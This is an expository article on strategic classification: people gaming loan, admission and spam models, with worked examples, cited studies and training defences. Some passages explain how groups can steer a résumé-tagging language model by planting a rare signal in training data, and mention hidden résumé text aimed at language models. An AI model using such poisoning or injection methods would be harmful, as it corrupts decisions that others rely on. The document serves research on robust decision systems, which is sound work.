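# Strategic manipulation of AI decision systems by the people they judge

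## What it means to game a decision system

Banks, welfare offices, employers and universities use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, support, hire or admit. The people being judged can adapt to these models. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) gives the examples of job applicants who tailor their résumés to the software that parses them and people seeking loans who adjust their credit card use to look like safer borrowers. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies how people change the information that goes into a model, how those changes affect its accuracy, and how to build a model that still produces good decisions despite them.

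The decision-maker is the institution that sets and uses the model. The subject is whoever the model judges, usually a person or a firm and sometimes a software agent. A feature is any information about the subject that is available to the model, such as income, test marks or the wording of a letter. The decision rule is the trained model plus its threshold, which together turn a subject's features into a yes or a no. The outcome is what the decision-maker cares about, such as whether a borrower repays or a student does well. Nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made, so the rule must rely on features that correlated with it in the past.

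*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with an example from school admissions. A child's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home. Based on past records alone, counting books would therefore help an admissions office predict which applicants will succeed. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who hear about the count can fill an attic with unread books, which raises the number without making the child a better student.

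Gaming means changing a feature without changing the outcome that the feature is meant to predict. Hardt and colleagues define it slightly differently, as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage. Their definition covers parents who fill an attic with unread books but not parents who forge a receipt for them, although the forgery damages the prediction just as much. Defining gaming by outcome covers both, and it doesn't imply wrongdoing. If a school selects children by the number of books at home, a gifted child from a home without any loses the place, and parents who buy a few hundred unread books bring about the decision the school would have wanted. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) notes that qualified subjects also have a reason to manipulate if they know that the rule will reject them.

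### The subject's best response

To predict what subjects will do, researchers usually credit them with a simple calculation. Suppose a subject starts with features x and the decision-maker has published a rule f. The subject can switch to other features x′ at a cost c(x, x′), the manipulation cost, which may consist of money, time or risk. The subject then picks the x′ that makes

benefit(f(x′)) − c(x, x′)

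as large as possible. This choice is the subject's best response. Staying put normally costs nothing, so a subject moves only if the better decision is worth the price of getting there. Hardt and colleagues score a rejection as −1 and an acceptance as +1, which makes the step from one to the other worth 2. In their model a rejected subject looks for the cheapest features that the rule would accept and adopts them if they cost less than 2.

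The decision-maker moves first by committing to a rule. The subjects see the rule and respond, and the rule then classifies them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The decision-maker is at a disadvantage because it sees only x′, never the original x. But if it knows the subjects' costs and benefits, it can work out in advance how they would respond to each possible rule and choose a rule accordingly.

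Both terms of the formula must be specified for any real case. The benefit may arrive all at once, when the subject crosses a threshold, or it may grow with every point of the score. Podimata finds both versions in the literature. With a single threshold, subjects stop trying to raise their scores once they cross it, and those already past it do nothing. If every extra point on a credit score lowered the interest rate, even the safest borrowers would have a reason to raise their scores.

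The cost function is harder to specify, and more depends on it. In the best-response model, it alone determines which changes are rational. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) makes this point when it calls the cost function a central modelling challenge. Some researchers take the cost to be proportional to the distance between the old features and the new, so a change in either direction costs something. Hardt and colleagues mostly use separable costs, where each state has its own cost regardless of how the subject reached it. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books, and getting rid of books is free. A third group of models replaces the smooth cost with a graph of possible manipulations, and subjects can move only along its edges.

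The cost of a change can also be the revenue a person gives up by making it. In one of Hardt and colleagues' examples, a spammer wants to get a message past a filter. Deleting the message's link to a malicious program takes only a second, but the spammer loses the revenue the link would have brought in.

Real people do not behave quite like this. Most work in the field assumes that subjects know the rule exactly. Podimata grants that this is far from the truth, but the assumption is useful for finding what a decision-maker can achieve in the worst case. Many models also assume that everyone faces the same costs. The assumption that people calculate perfectly is easier to relax. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* requires only that each subject secure at least some fixed fraction of the best net gain available, so a person who finds a decent manipulation but misses the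 ideal one still fits the model.

### A bank with a single score

In an invented example, a bank has 101 applicants, one at each whole score from 0 to 100. Those who start at 60 or above will repay a loan, and the rest will not. A loan is worth 10 to any applicant. Each extra point of score costs 1 and doesn't make the applicant more able to repay. For instance, an applicant might open more credit accounts because the scoring formula rewards them. Applicants raise their scores to qualify whenever the loan is worth at least as much as the points cost.

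The bank studies its records from before anyone knew about the score and sets the threshold at 60. On those records the rule makes no mistakes, and all 41 loans are repaid. Then the bank publishes the threshold. An applicant at 59 can now get a loan worth 10 by paying 1, and an applicant at 55 can get one by paying 5. The applicant at 50 only breaks even by paying 10, but does so anyway. The applicant at 49 would have to pay 11, more than the loan is worth, and doesn't. Everyone from 50 to 59 therefore moves up to 60, and the bank makes 51 loans instead of 41, 10 of which go bad.

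Hardt and colleagues settle ties the other way, so a subject who is indifferent between moving and staying stays. Under their convention, the applicant at 50 would stay there, and the bank would make nine bad loans. The choice of convention can shift a calculated threshold by a point, but it makes no substantive difference.

The number of bad loans depends on the ratio of the loan's benefit to the cost of a point. If each point cost 2, only applicants with scores from 55 to 59 would find it worthwhile to raise them, and the bank would make five bad loans. If the loan were worth 20 and points still cost 1, applicants with scores as low as 40 would raise them, and the bank would make 20 bad loans. Without knowing this ratio, a bank cannot predict how badly its rule will fail, even if it knows everything about repayment.

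All the new errors occur at a score of exactly 60. Applicants who score from 0 to 49 still don't get a loan, and those who score above 60 still repay. In the old records, one applicant scored 60 and repaid. After publication, eleven applicants score 60 and one of them repays, and no one scores from 50 to 59.

### Why ordinary training fails here

Ordinary supervised learning takes a sample of past cases with known outcomes and looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on them. Trusting that rule on new cases means assuming that they come from the same distribution as the old ones. This is often reasonable for forecasting weather or sorting fruit, because weather and fruit don't change in response to the rule.

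People who want a loan may well change their features in response to the bank's rule. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) describes a mismatch in timing, in which the decision-maker trains on the original features and users modify theirs once the trained rule is in use. In the notation above, ordinary training picks f so that f(x) agrees with the outcome as often as possible. But the bank will decide by f(x′), where the modified features x′ depend on f. It should therefore look for a rule whose decisions are right after every subject has made a best response to it. A rule that does well in ordinary training can do poorly once subjects respond.

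The usual remedies for a disappointing model do not help much. More data would not have helped the bank, since a million past applicants with the same pattern of repayment would only have made it more confident in the threshold of 60. Testing the rule on records the bank had set aside would have shown no errors, because those records also date from before applicants began responding to the rule. In use, the rule gets 91 of 101 applicants right. Choosing features by how well they predicted repayment in the past can make things worse, since the number of books in the home passes that test easily.

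### Where the idea comes from

Economists studied this problem long before anyone trained a classifier on loan records. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it was forecasting. The best-known formulation comes from Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that his work there had found a stable relation between the demand for money and interest rates, which the Bank used as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971. The equation for the broad measure of money broke down within a couple of years. Writing about such failures for a 1975 conference in Australia, he joked in a footnote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government tries to use it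 for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is looser. Goodhart attributed the British breakdown to banks competing hard for deposits after the old controls were lifted, which is not the same as trying to look good on a measure. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) gave a general reason for such breakdowns. The equations in an economic model summarise decisions that people make under the current policy. People decide differently under a new policy, so the equations change, and simulations with the old ones are no guide to what the new policy will do.

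Computer scientists first studied gaming by spammers and fraudsters. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) credits Dalvi and colleagues with first pointing out that people who respond to a published classifier can spoil what it has learned. Hardt and colleagues describe that early work as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) dropped this assumption, since a fraudster's wish for profit is not the exact opposite of an email provider's wish to catch spam without losing genuine mail. It also let the learner commit to a filter first and the senders respond to it. Hardt and colleagues applied the same sequence to people whom the decision-maker may be glad to accept, such as good students. They sought accurate decisions across the whole population, whereas Brückner and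 Scheffer had defined the solution of the game on the sample at hand. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) widened the question to any model whose use changes the data it later receives, with gaming as a special case.

The field is not yet settled. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) opened by acknowledging that, despite a flurry of research, strategic classification algorithms were not in widespread use. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives an example of a very simple class of rules that can be learned from data when subjects don't respond to the rules but can't be learned when they do, even if the costs of responding are simple.

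The first step in building a decision rule, or judging whether an existing one will hold up, is to tell gaming apart from honest improvement and from attacks by outsiders, since each calls for a different response. The next is to train the rule on features as they will be after subjects respond to it. This requires measuring how people actually behave and how hard it is for them to change their features, and planning how to retrain when each new version of the rule alters the data again. The decision-maker can also choose features that are hard to game, check claims and punish false ones, or keep part of the rule private. Most of these defences burden honest subjects, and someone has to measure that burden too. Much of this work has to be redone when a language model does the judging or when the subjects are themselves AI agents.

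## Telling gaming from honest improvement and from outside attack

After the bank in the loan example published its threshold of 60, eleven applicants scored exactly 60 and nobody scored from 50 to 59. The bank could learn only from repayment, not from the scores, whether the ten who had moved up to 60 were gaming the system or had really improved. If they had opened extra credit accounts to raise their scores, they would default. If they had paid off old debts and so become able to repay, the bank would have gained ten good customers, but it would lose them all if it mistook them for gamers and raised its threshold out of their reach.

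Paying off the debts is improvement because it changes the outcome as well as the applicant's features. To distinguish improvement from gaming, *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* treats each response as an intervention in a causal model and compares the outcomes with and without it. The bank can't make this comparison for a single applicant because it can observe only one of the two outcomes. It can estimate the average effect among everyone who changed their features, much as a medical trial estimates the effect of a treatment on the people who took it.

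The same person may game in one situation and improve in another. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, give every subject both options, as a student can cheat in an exam or study for it. They assume that improving costs more but tends to raise the score further, and that neither is certain to raise it enough. If acceptance is worth 1, a subject who is d points short of the threshold prefers improving to gaming when

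P(improving adds at least d) − P(gaming adds at least d) > cost of improving − cost of gaming.

Suppose passing a test is worth 1 to a student, and the effort of cheating takes 0.1 from that and the effort of studying 0.3. A student two marks short would pass by either method, and so cheats because it takes less effort. For a student eight marks short, cheating might work 40% of the time and studying 90%. This student studies, because the net gain is 0.6 from studying and 0.3 from cheating. A student 30 marks short does nothing, because neither method would help. Under these assumptions, gaming is most common just below the threshold, so a decision-maker should look for it there first.

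### The three responses compared

An outside attacker wants the system to fail, not just to judge them favourably. The attacker may be a vandal, a business rival or a protester, and need not be someone the system judges.

| | Gaming | Improvement | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acceptance | Acceptance | Errors of any kind |
| Direction of change | Towards acceptance, while the outcome stays the same | Towards acceptance, and the outcome changes too | Any direction |
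| Budget | At most what acceptance is worth to the subject | The same, though improving usually costs more | Whatever the attacker will spend; most models simply cap the size of the change |
| Knowledge of the rule | Often partial, from published criteria, advice and experience | Little, beyond knowing what the institution values | Complete in many models; in practice, whatever the attacker can find out by probing |
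| Legal standing | Often lawful and sometimes protected, unless it involves fraud | Lawful | Often unlawful |
| Suitable remedy | Train for the response, use features that are hard to move, check claims | Reward it | Train for the worst case, restrict access, detect and exclude the attacker |

Whether the law helps or hinders gaming depends on the field. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, find that American credit, labour and insurance law often helps people to game. Such laws may require decision-makers to disclose how they decide, forbid them to use some traits that people can't change, or limit what they may collect about people. Tax law and the law of criminal investigation tend to hinder gaming by compelling people to disclose the truth or prohibiting them from avoiding scrutiny. A designer therefore can't assume that a countermeasure is lawful just because gaming is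 a nuisance.

Subjects differ from attackers in ways that help the designer. They all want acceptance, so the designer knows in advance which direction their changes will take. Many of them are also qualified. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, point out that a qualified subject who changes features to gain acceptance causes no error, because acceptance was the right decision. Gaming therefore reduces accuracy only when it gets an unqualified subject accepted.

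The decision-maker can't simply shut out the people it judges. An email provider loses nothing by blocking a server that sends malicious programs, but a bank that refused everyone who had ever tried to raise a credit score would turn away much of its own business.

### The loan example with an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants the bank to make mistakes and can move any applicant's score by up to 10 points in either direction. With the threshold at 60, the attacker raises scores of 50 to 59 to at least 60 and lowers scores of 60 to 69 to below 60. The bank then makes ten bad loans and refuses ten people who would have repaid.

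Moving the threshold can change the mixture of errors but can't bring the total below 20. At 65, the attacker can get five bad applicants accepted and keep out 15 good ones. At 50, the bank refuses nobody who would have repaid but makes 20 bad loans. For any threshold t from 10 to 91, the attacker can place each of the 20 applicants with scores from t − 10 to t + 9 on either side of it, and always chooses the wrong side. When the threshold is closer to either end of the scale, the attacker can move fewer applicants across it, but the bank accepts or refuses nearly everyone and makes even more errors.

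The bank's real applicants can change their scores by up to 10 points, just as the attacker can, but they only move them up. A threshold of 70 classifies them all correctly, as the next section explains. The whole difference between 20 errors and none therefore comes from the attacker's aim.

An attack is also harder to detect from the bank's records. The bank learns about the ten bad loans when the borrowers default, but its repayment data can't show that the ten good applicants it refused would have repaid.

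A real system may face applicants and attackers together. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) covers both in one framework, with subjects who all want acceptance at one extreme and wholly adversarial points at the other. The paper studies linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. It extends the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity that governs how many examples a learner needs, to cover strategic behaviour. For linear rules, the extended measure never exceeds the ordinary one, so the errors that no rule can avoid are a bigger worry than a shortage of data.

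### Training against what an opponent wants

Engineers who fear attack often use adversarial training. They look for the rule f that does best when an opponent makes the most harmful change δ to each input x, within a fixed limit on the size of the change:

minimise over f the average of max over δ of loss(y, f(x + δ)),

where y is the true class. This opponent gains from every possible error. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, argue that real opponents seldom do. A seller on an online market wants a product to look better than it is, never worse. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more from turning a stop sign into a yield sign than from confusing two signs that forbid much the same thing.

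Their alternative, strategic training, describes each opponent by a utility u(y, ŷ), the gain from having an input of true class y classified as ŷ. The opponent makes the change δᵤ that brings the highest utility. A designer who is unsure of the opponent's motives lists all the plausible utilities in an incentive uncertainty set U, and then trains against the worst of them:

minimise over f the max over u in U of the average of loss(y, f(x + δᵤ)).

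Strategic training becomes adversarial training when U contains every possible utility, because the worst opponent is then one who gains from any error. It becomes ordinary training when U contains only the utility of an opponent who gains nothing. Removing utilities from U can never raise the lowest error the designer can achieve, because it leaves fewer threats to defend against. For the bank's applicants, U would need only one utility, a gain from turning a rejection into an acceptance.

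Ehrenberg and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. In one experiment, they assumed that the opponent gains only by making an animal pass for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal, such as a dog for a truck. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, classified correctly.

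| Training method | Unaltered images | Opponent who wants animal–vehicle confusions | Opponent who wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Knowing the opponent's rough aim added six points against that opponent and more than five on unaltered images. The last column shows that a wrong guess lost about 12 points against an opponent who would accept any error.

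The gain from strategic training over adversarial training depends on which errors the opponent wants. When the opponent wanted confusions within a group, such as a dog passing for a cat, strategic training scored only slightly higher, at 52.5% compared with 49.6%, and did slightly worse on unaltered images. Adversarial attacks mostly produce confusions of this kind anyway, so ruling out other errors helps little. The same comparison on a collection of road signs gave 64.9% for strategic training and 55.4% for adversarial training. On the road signs, the strategically trained network also did better against an opponent who wanted any error, at 61.7% compared with 53.9%, although it had not been trained against one.

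Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested a hedge, training mostly against the expected opponent and partly against others. This reduced the damage from a wrong guess about the opponent, but it still gave less protection than adversarial training against the worst unexpected opponent. The experiments used small changes to image pixels, and every opponent had the same limit and no penalty for changes within it. The results support the principle that a designer should defend only against changes that somebody has a reason to make, but a bank couldn't use them to estimate how many points of accuracy it would gain.

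### Fraud

An applicant who forges a payslip wants the same thing as one who opens an unneeded credit account. Forgery counts as gaming too, and a designer can predict its direction just as well. But forging a document may take minutes, whereas building up a real record takes years. The main deterrent to forgery is the risk of getting caught, so audits and penalties are the natural remedy. Training against the worst case would protect the bank from changes that no forger wants, and it would hurt honest applicants.

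Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, point out that subjects can rarely break into a decision-maker's data and falsify it. Most can only change the behaviour that the data records. This protection disappears when a system accepts documents or text from the subject without checking them, as when applicants hide text in a résumé for a language model to read.

Fraud becomes an outside attack when the aim is to worsen someone else's result rather than improve one's own. A firm that buys false praise for itself is gaming a ranking, but if it buys false complaints about a competitor, it is lowering the competitor's features. A defence built on the assumption that everyone seeks acceptance will miss this.

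### Subjects who coordinate

So far each subject has responded alone to an existing rule. One person supplies too little of a platform's training data to change the rule itself, but a group may supply enough. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study groups who agree to alter their data so that a firm's next model will serve them better.

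In their model a fraction α of the population joins. The firm then trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the original population and P* is the members' altered data. Suppose the members want the firm to give a favourable label to any record that carries a certain signal, such as an odd piece of formatting in a résumé. They add the signal to their own records and attach the label they want. Afterwards they succeed with anyone who adds the signal and gets the label. If the firm's classifier is exactly optimal for the data it trains on, the success rate is at least

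1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ.

Here ξ is the share of the original population that already carries the signal. Δ is how much less likely the favourable label is than the most likely label among those records, and is at most 1. If one record in a thousand carries the signal by chance and Δ is 1, a group of 1% of the population succeeds at least 90% of the time. If one record in a hundred carries it, the guaranteed success rate for the same group drops to 1%. A rare signal works because nearly every record that carries it comes from a member, so the firm's best prediction for such records is whatever label the members have chosen.

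Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform, using a language model they trained to tag each one with up to ten IT skills. The members inserted an unusual small dash after every twentieth word. When they could also change the skill labels, fewer than 125 altered résumés out of 25,000 gave them control of the model's output. When they could change only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill. That was enough to get the skill onto the model's list but not reliably into first place. Models with less training were harder to steer, so a firm that trains its model longer to make it accurate may also make it easier to steer.

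Coordination of this kind resembles both gaming and attack. The method is close to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a training set, but the aim is a better result for the members, and Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". Unlike ordinary gaming, it changes the rule, so a defence that only anticipates responses to a fixed rule offers no protection. However, the group needs access to the training data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) notes that users often have no control over that data and proposes that they pool their queries to imitate the deployed model, then use the imitation to find changes that will get past the original.

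Groups also coordinate against systems that don't learn. In 2019 two drivers for the delivery company DoorDash started #DeclineNow, a campaign asking drivers to refuse any order paying less than $7. They believed that the platform would offer a refused order to another driver for perhaps 25 cents more. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign mathematically. In the model, an order starts at $4 and reaches $7 after twelve refusals, so a participant gets it only if all thirteen offers go to participants. If participants make up a share q of the idle drivers, this happens with probability q¹³, which is about one order in 8,000 when half of the idle drivers take part and about one in four when nine in ten do. The other orders go to drivers who accept anything, and who often collect extra pay because participants refused first.

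In this model, the campaign always raises average earnings, but whether a driver gains by joining depends on how many drivers are waiting. When drivers are scarce, the platform has no one else to offer orders to, and a participant earns $6 an hour more than a driver who accepts everything, given the values Sigg and colleagues chose. When drivers are plentiful, participants can be worse off than drivers who ignore the campaign, unless nearly everyone joins. Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts so that fewer compete at once. These results come from theory and simulation, and the number of orders per hour is an estimate they could not document.

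Field evidence is more limited. VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes a Facebook group of more than 26,000 members and an informal comparison by drivers. Those who declined orders selectively grossed $21.15 an hour, against $12.41 for those who took every order. The comparison covered only about nine hours of work and can't separate the effect of collective pressure from the benefit of choosing better orders.

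### Whether "gaming" is a fair word

VICE describes the drivers as "collectively gaming the DoorDash app's algorithm by exercising their right to choose". They can be doing both, so gaming an algorithm isn't necessarily wrong. Food couriers in general have reasons to look for workarounds. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) describes platforms that hold large amounts of data on couriers' behaviour but give them very little usable information, so couriers have to guess what will keep their performance figures up.

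Cofone and Strandburg object more generally to the word "gaming". They show that companies and governments regularly cite the danger of gaming to justify secrecy, usually without weighing the harm it would do against the benefits of openness. In their view, strategic behaviour harms society only when it makes a feature less informative about what the decision-maker wants to know. Sometimes it corrects a mistake in the rule, as when buying books that go unread gets a gifted child into a school that would have wanted to admit them. Bambauer and Zarsky add that gaming gives people some control over the measure by which others judge them, and that this control is valuable in itself.

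A designer still needs a word for the damage, whether or not anyone is to blame for it. The ten applicants who raised their scores to 60 may each have acted reasonably, but the bank has ten bad loans and will probably pass the cost on to other borrowers. People who are less able or less willing to game the system can also lose out to those who do. Defining gaming by its outcome also separates it from honest improvement, so that institutions aren't tempted to discourage improvement.

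The definition does take the decision-maker's choice of outcome for granted, and the objection still holds on that point. Suppose DoorDash treats a refusal as a sign of the lowest pay a driver will accept. A driver who refuses a $4 order because they would lose money on it has given the platform accurate information. A driver who would have taken the $4 but holds out for $7 has made the signal less accurate. That counts as gaming under the definition, though in other workplaces people would call it bargaining. A platform that treats it as an attack may end up punishing workers for a pay dispute. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a study of people who do online data tasks for AI companies, one worker recalled that colleagues were banned after complaining together about a pay cut.

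## Training a rule that expects manipulation

The bank in the loan example can avoid every error by publishing a threshold of 70 instead of 60, because its applicants, unlike an outside attacker, only raise their scores. The applicant at 60 pays 10 to reach 70, which is what the loan is worth, and those from 61 to 69 pay less. The applicant at 59 would have to pay 11, so he doesn't raise his score. The bank makes 41 loans and all of them are repaid, but good applicants below 70 now have to buy points they didn't need before.

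On the old records, a threshold of 70 looks like a mistake, since it turns away ten people who would have repaid. It works because the bank commits to it before the applicants respond, as in any Stackelberg game. A decision-maker who trains for this game looks for the rule f that will

minimise the share of subjects for whom f(x′) ≠ y,

where y is the true class and x′ is the subject's best response. This is harder than ordinary training because f now does two jobs: it determines where subjects move, and it classifies them once they get there.

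The shift in the threshold has to match how far subjects can raise their scores. With a threshold of 65, applicants who start at 55 or higher can qualify, and the bank makes five bad loans. With a threshold of 75, nobody who starts below 65 can qualify, and the bank refuses five good applicants.

### From many features to one threshold

An admissions office or a spam filter looks at many features, so it has no obvious single threshold to move. Hardt and colleagues found that it can still reduce the problem to one if costs are separable, meaning that

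c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)).

Here c₂ is the price of the features a subject ends up with, and c₁ is the value of those they started with. For books in the home, each is the price of the corresponding collection.

Take any rule at all, however intricate. A rejected subject looks for the cheapest features that the rule accepts, and with separable costs the same features are cheapest for everyone. Call their price s. Acceptance is worth 2 in this model, so every subject with c₁(x) above s − 2 gets in and nobody else does. The rest of the rule makes no difference. The decision-maker could replace it with "accept anyone whose features cost at least s" and end up accepting exactly the same people. It therefore only has to choose s, which it can do in four steps:

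1. Take a sample of past subjects with known outcomes and compute c₁ for each from their original features.
2. For each subject, find the highest price they could reach by spending no more than 2. These prices are the only values of s worth testing, because the number of errors changes only when s passes the limit of somebody in the sample.
3. For each candidate s, count the errors that would result from accepting everyone whose original c₁ is at least s − 2.
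4. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors as a threshold on c₂.

To put the bank's applicants on this scale, let a loan be worth 2 and each point cost 0.2. The applicant at 60 starts with features worth 12 and can reach 14, which is a score of 70. Accepting everyone who started at 12 or more produces no errors on the old records, so the bank publishes 70. It needs no experiments on applicants, but it does need to know what a point costs them. (The proof avoids ties by assuming that no move costs exactly 2.)

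The method needs little data. Sundaram and colleagues proved that with separable costs, the strategic VC dimension, a measure of how much data is needed to learn a rule, is at most 2, no matter how complex the class of rules. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable error even when the true relation between features and outcome is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn.

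But the lowest achievable error may be high. Suppose raising a feature costs subjects a fixed amount per unit and lowering it costs nothing. The best rule then weights each feature by its cost per unit, regardless of how well it predicts the outcome. A feature that costs nothing to change gets no weight. If the costly features predict success poorly, the algorithm's near-optimal rule will still make many mistakes.

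Costs are often not separable. A family might raise a child's chances by buying books or by paying a tutor, and would choose whichever was cheaper for them. Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to costs that are the minimum of k separable ones, but its running time grows roughly as the sample size to the power k. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method that always worked would also efficiently solve a huge family of problems that have no known efficient solution.

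The proof uses a population in which every move takes either 1.5 units of effort, which is worthwhile for the subject, or 2.5, which is not. The decision-maker can't accept the good subjects' own features, because a large crowd of bad subjects could copy them. It can admit good subjects only by accepting certain intermediate features, and accepting any of these also admits two groups of bad subjects. This is worthwhile only if the chosen features together admit few bad groups, and finding such a choice amounts to solving 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The problem remains just as hard if the decision-maker knows everyone's true class. This is a worst-case result, and many real populations may be easier.

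### Weighting features by the cost of faking them

Moving the threshold to 70 also assumes that every applicant finds it equally hard to gain a point. If it were twice as hard for half of them, a threshold of 70 would shut out good applicants from that half who scored 60 to 64, but a threshold of 65 would let in bad applicants from the other half who scored 55 to 59. When people differ in how easily they can game the rule, the decision-maker has to change how much it relies on each feature.

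Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, developed a method for this and tested it on smartphone users in Kenya. The rule is a weighted sum, β₀ + β·x, and a subject's benefit equals the score, so every extra point is worth having. Changing features from x to x′ costs

½(x′ − x)ᵀC(x′ − x).

The diagonal entries of the matrix C describe how quickly each feature becomes expensive to change. The other entries describe whether changing one feature makes another cheaper or dearer to change. A subject keeps raising each feature until the next small increase would cost as much as it adds to the score. That happens when β = C(x′ − x), so the subject ends up at

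x′ = x + C⁻¹β.

The decision-maker can now fit the rule to the features it will actually see, by choosing β₀ and β to minimise the average of

(y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β))².

If C is the same for everyone, all scores rise by the same amount, and the decision-maker can subtract that amount through β₀, much as the bank raised its threshold from 60 to 70. Differences in C cause the harm, because a high score can then come from either being a good subject or being skilled at gaming. Björkegren and colleagues model these differences by giving each person a gaming ability that scales their costs up or down.

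A small example shows what this does to the weights. Two independent features, each with variance 1, predict an outcome with true weights of 1.4 and 1. The first feature predicts better but is eight times cheaper to fake. These weights and this cost ratio come from one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations; the rest is simplified. Half the people can't fake anything. For the other half, the diagonal entries of C are 0.5 and 4, so they raise the first feature by 2β₁ and the second by β₂/4. Their scores rise by 2β₁² + β₂²/4. If β₀ corrects for the average rise, the expected squared error, leaving out noise that no rule could predict, is

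(1.4 − β₁)² + (1 − β₂)² + (β₁² + β₂²/8)².

The first two terms are the loss from departing from the true weights, and the third is the loss from gaming. The table compares three ways of choosing the weights.

| Method | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Error without gaming | Error with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.35 |
| LASSO, with the best possible penalty | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
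| Fitted to features after gaming | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The ordinary rule does worse than giving everyone the average score, which would produce an error of 2.96. The strategy-robust rule relies more on the weaker predictor because that predictor is harder to fake.

LASSO is a common way to simplify a model by penalising the total size of its weights. In this example it subtracts the same amount from both weights, so as the penalty grows, the second feature drops out first and the rule relies entirely on the first, which is easier to fake. The table also overstates how well LASSO would do in practice, because it uses the penalty that works best once people are gaming the rule. An engineer who tuned the penalty on old records would have chosen almost no penalty, because the ordinary weights are already right for those records.

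Gaming can occasionally improve predictions. If the people who find it easiest to raise a feature are also the ones the decision-maker wants, their extra effort helps identify them. Björkegren and colleagues simulated such a case, and even the ordinary rule predicted better with manipulation than without it.

### Committing to underuse the data

A decision-maker could try to find the right weights by refitting the rule to new data until it stops changing. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that this leaves too much weight on data that people can manipulate. They study a single feature, which equals the subject's true quality plus an amount of gaming that grows with the rule's weight β and with the subject's gaming ability. In their main example, quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has variance 1. The expected squared error is then

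(1 − β)² + β⁴.

A naive decision-maker gives the feature a weight of β = 1, which would be right if nobody gamed it. The error is 1, the same as from ignoring the feature. Refitting the rule until the weight settles gives a weight of about 0.68 and an error of 0.32. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

Because 0.68 is the best weight for the data the rule receives, a slightly lower weight fits those data almost as well. A lower weight also gives subjects less reason to game the rule, so the data become more accurate in proportion to the cut. A small enough cut therefore always improves the rule overall.

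A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to. Once subjects have responded to it, the weight that best fits the new data is 0.74, and an analyst who saw only those data would recommend raising the weight. Competition makes this harder if many banks share the same borrowers, because a bank that underuses credit scores puts itself at a disadvantage, while all the banks benefit from more honest scores. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this may justify government intervention.

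In this example, commitment reduces the error only slightly. Even when gaming is extremely easy, the best weight is never more than about a fifth below the one that refitting reaches. The gain can be much larger if the people who game the most are those with the lowest quality. The argument can fail if the decision-maker values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who are good at preparing for tests also do well in its courses.

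### Training larger models

Many modern models have too many weights for formulas like these. *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, by Levanon and Rosenfeld, adapts the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. This is difficult because a tiny change in the weights may make no difference to a subject, or may suddenly make it worthwhile to cross the threshold, so the computer can't calculate which direction is better.

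*Strategic Classification Made Practical* replaces the hard threshold in the subject's calculation with a smooth curve, so that the simulated response changes gradually with the model's weights. For each training example, a solver finds the subject's approximate best response, the model classifies the altered features, and the training algorithm works backwards through both steps to update the weights. This also works for neural networks if the score is linear in the features subjects can change and their costs are convex, meaning that each further change costs at least as much as the last.

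Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the method on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier trained the ordinary way was right in 81% of cases when nobody responded to it, but in only about 54% when spammers did. Training it to anticipate their response brought accuracy back to about 80%. In another test, a network predicted bankruptcy from the financial history of firms that could alter only their latest figures. Training that anticipated manipulation beat ordinary training by roughly 15 percentage points.

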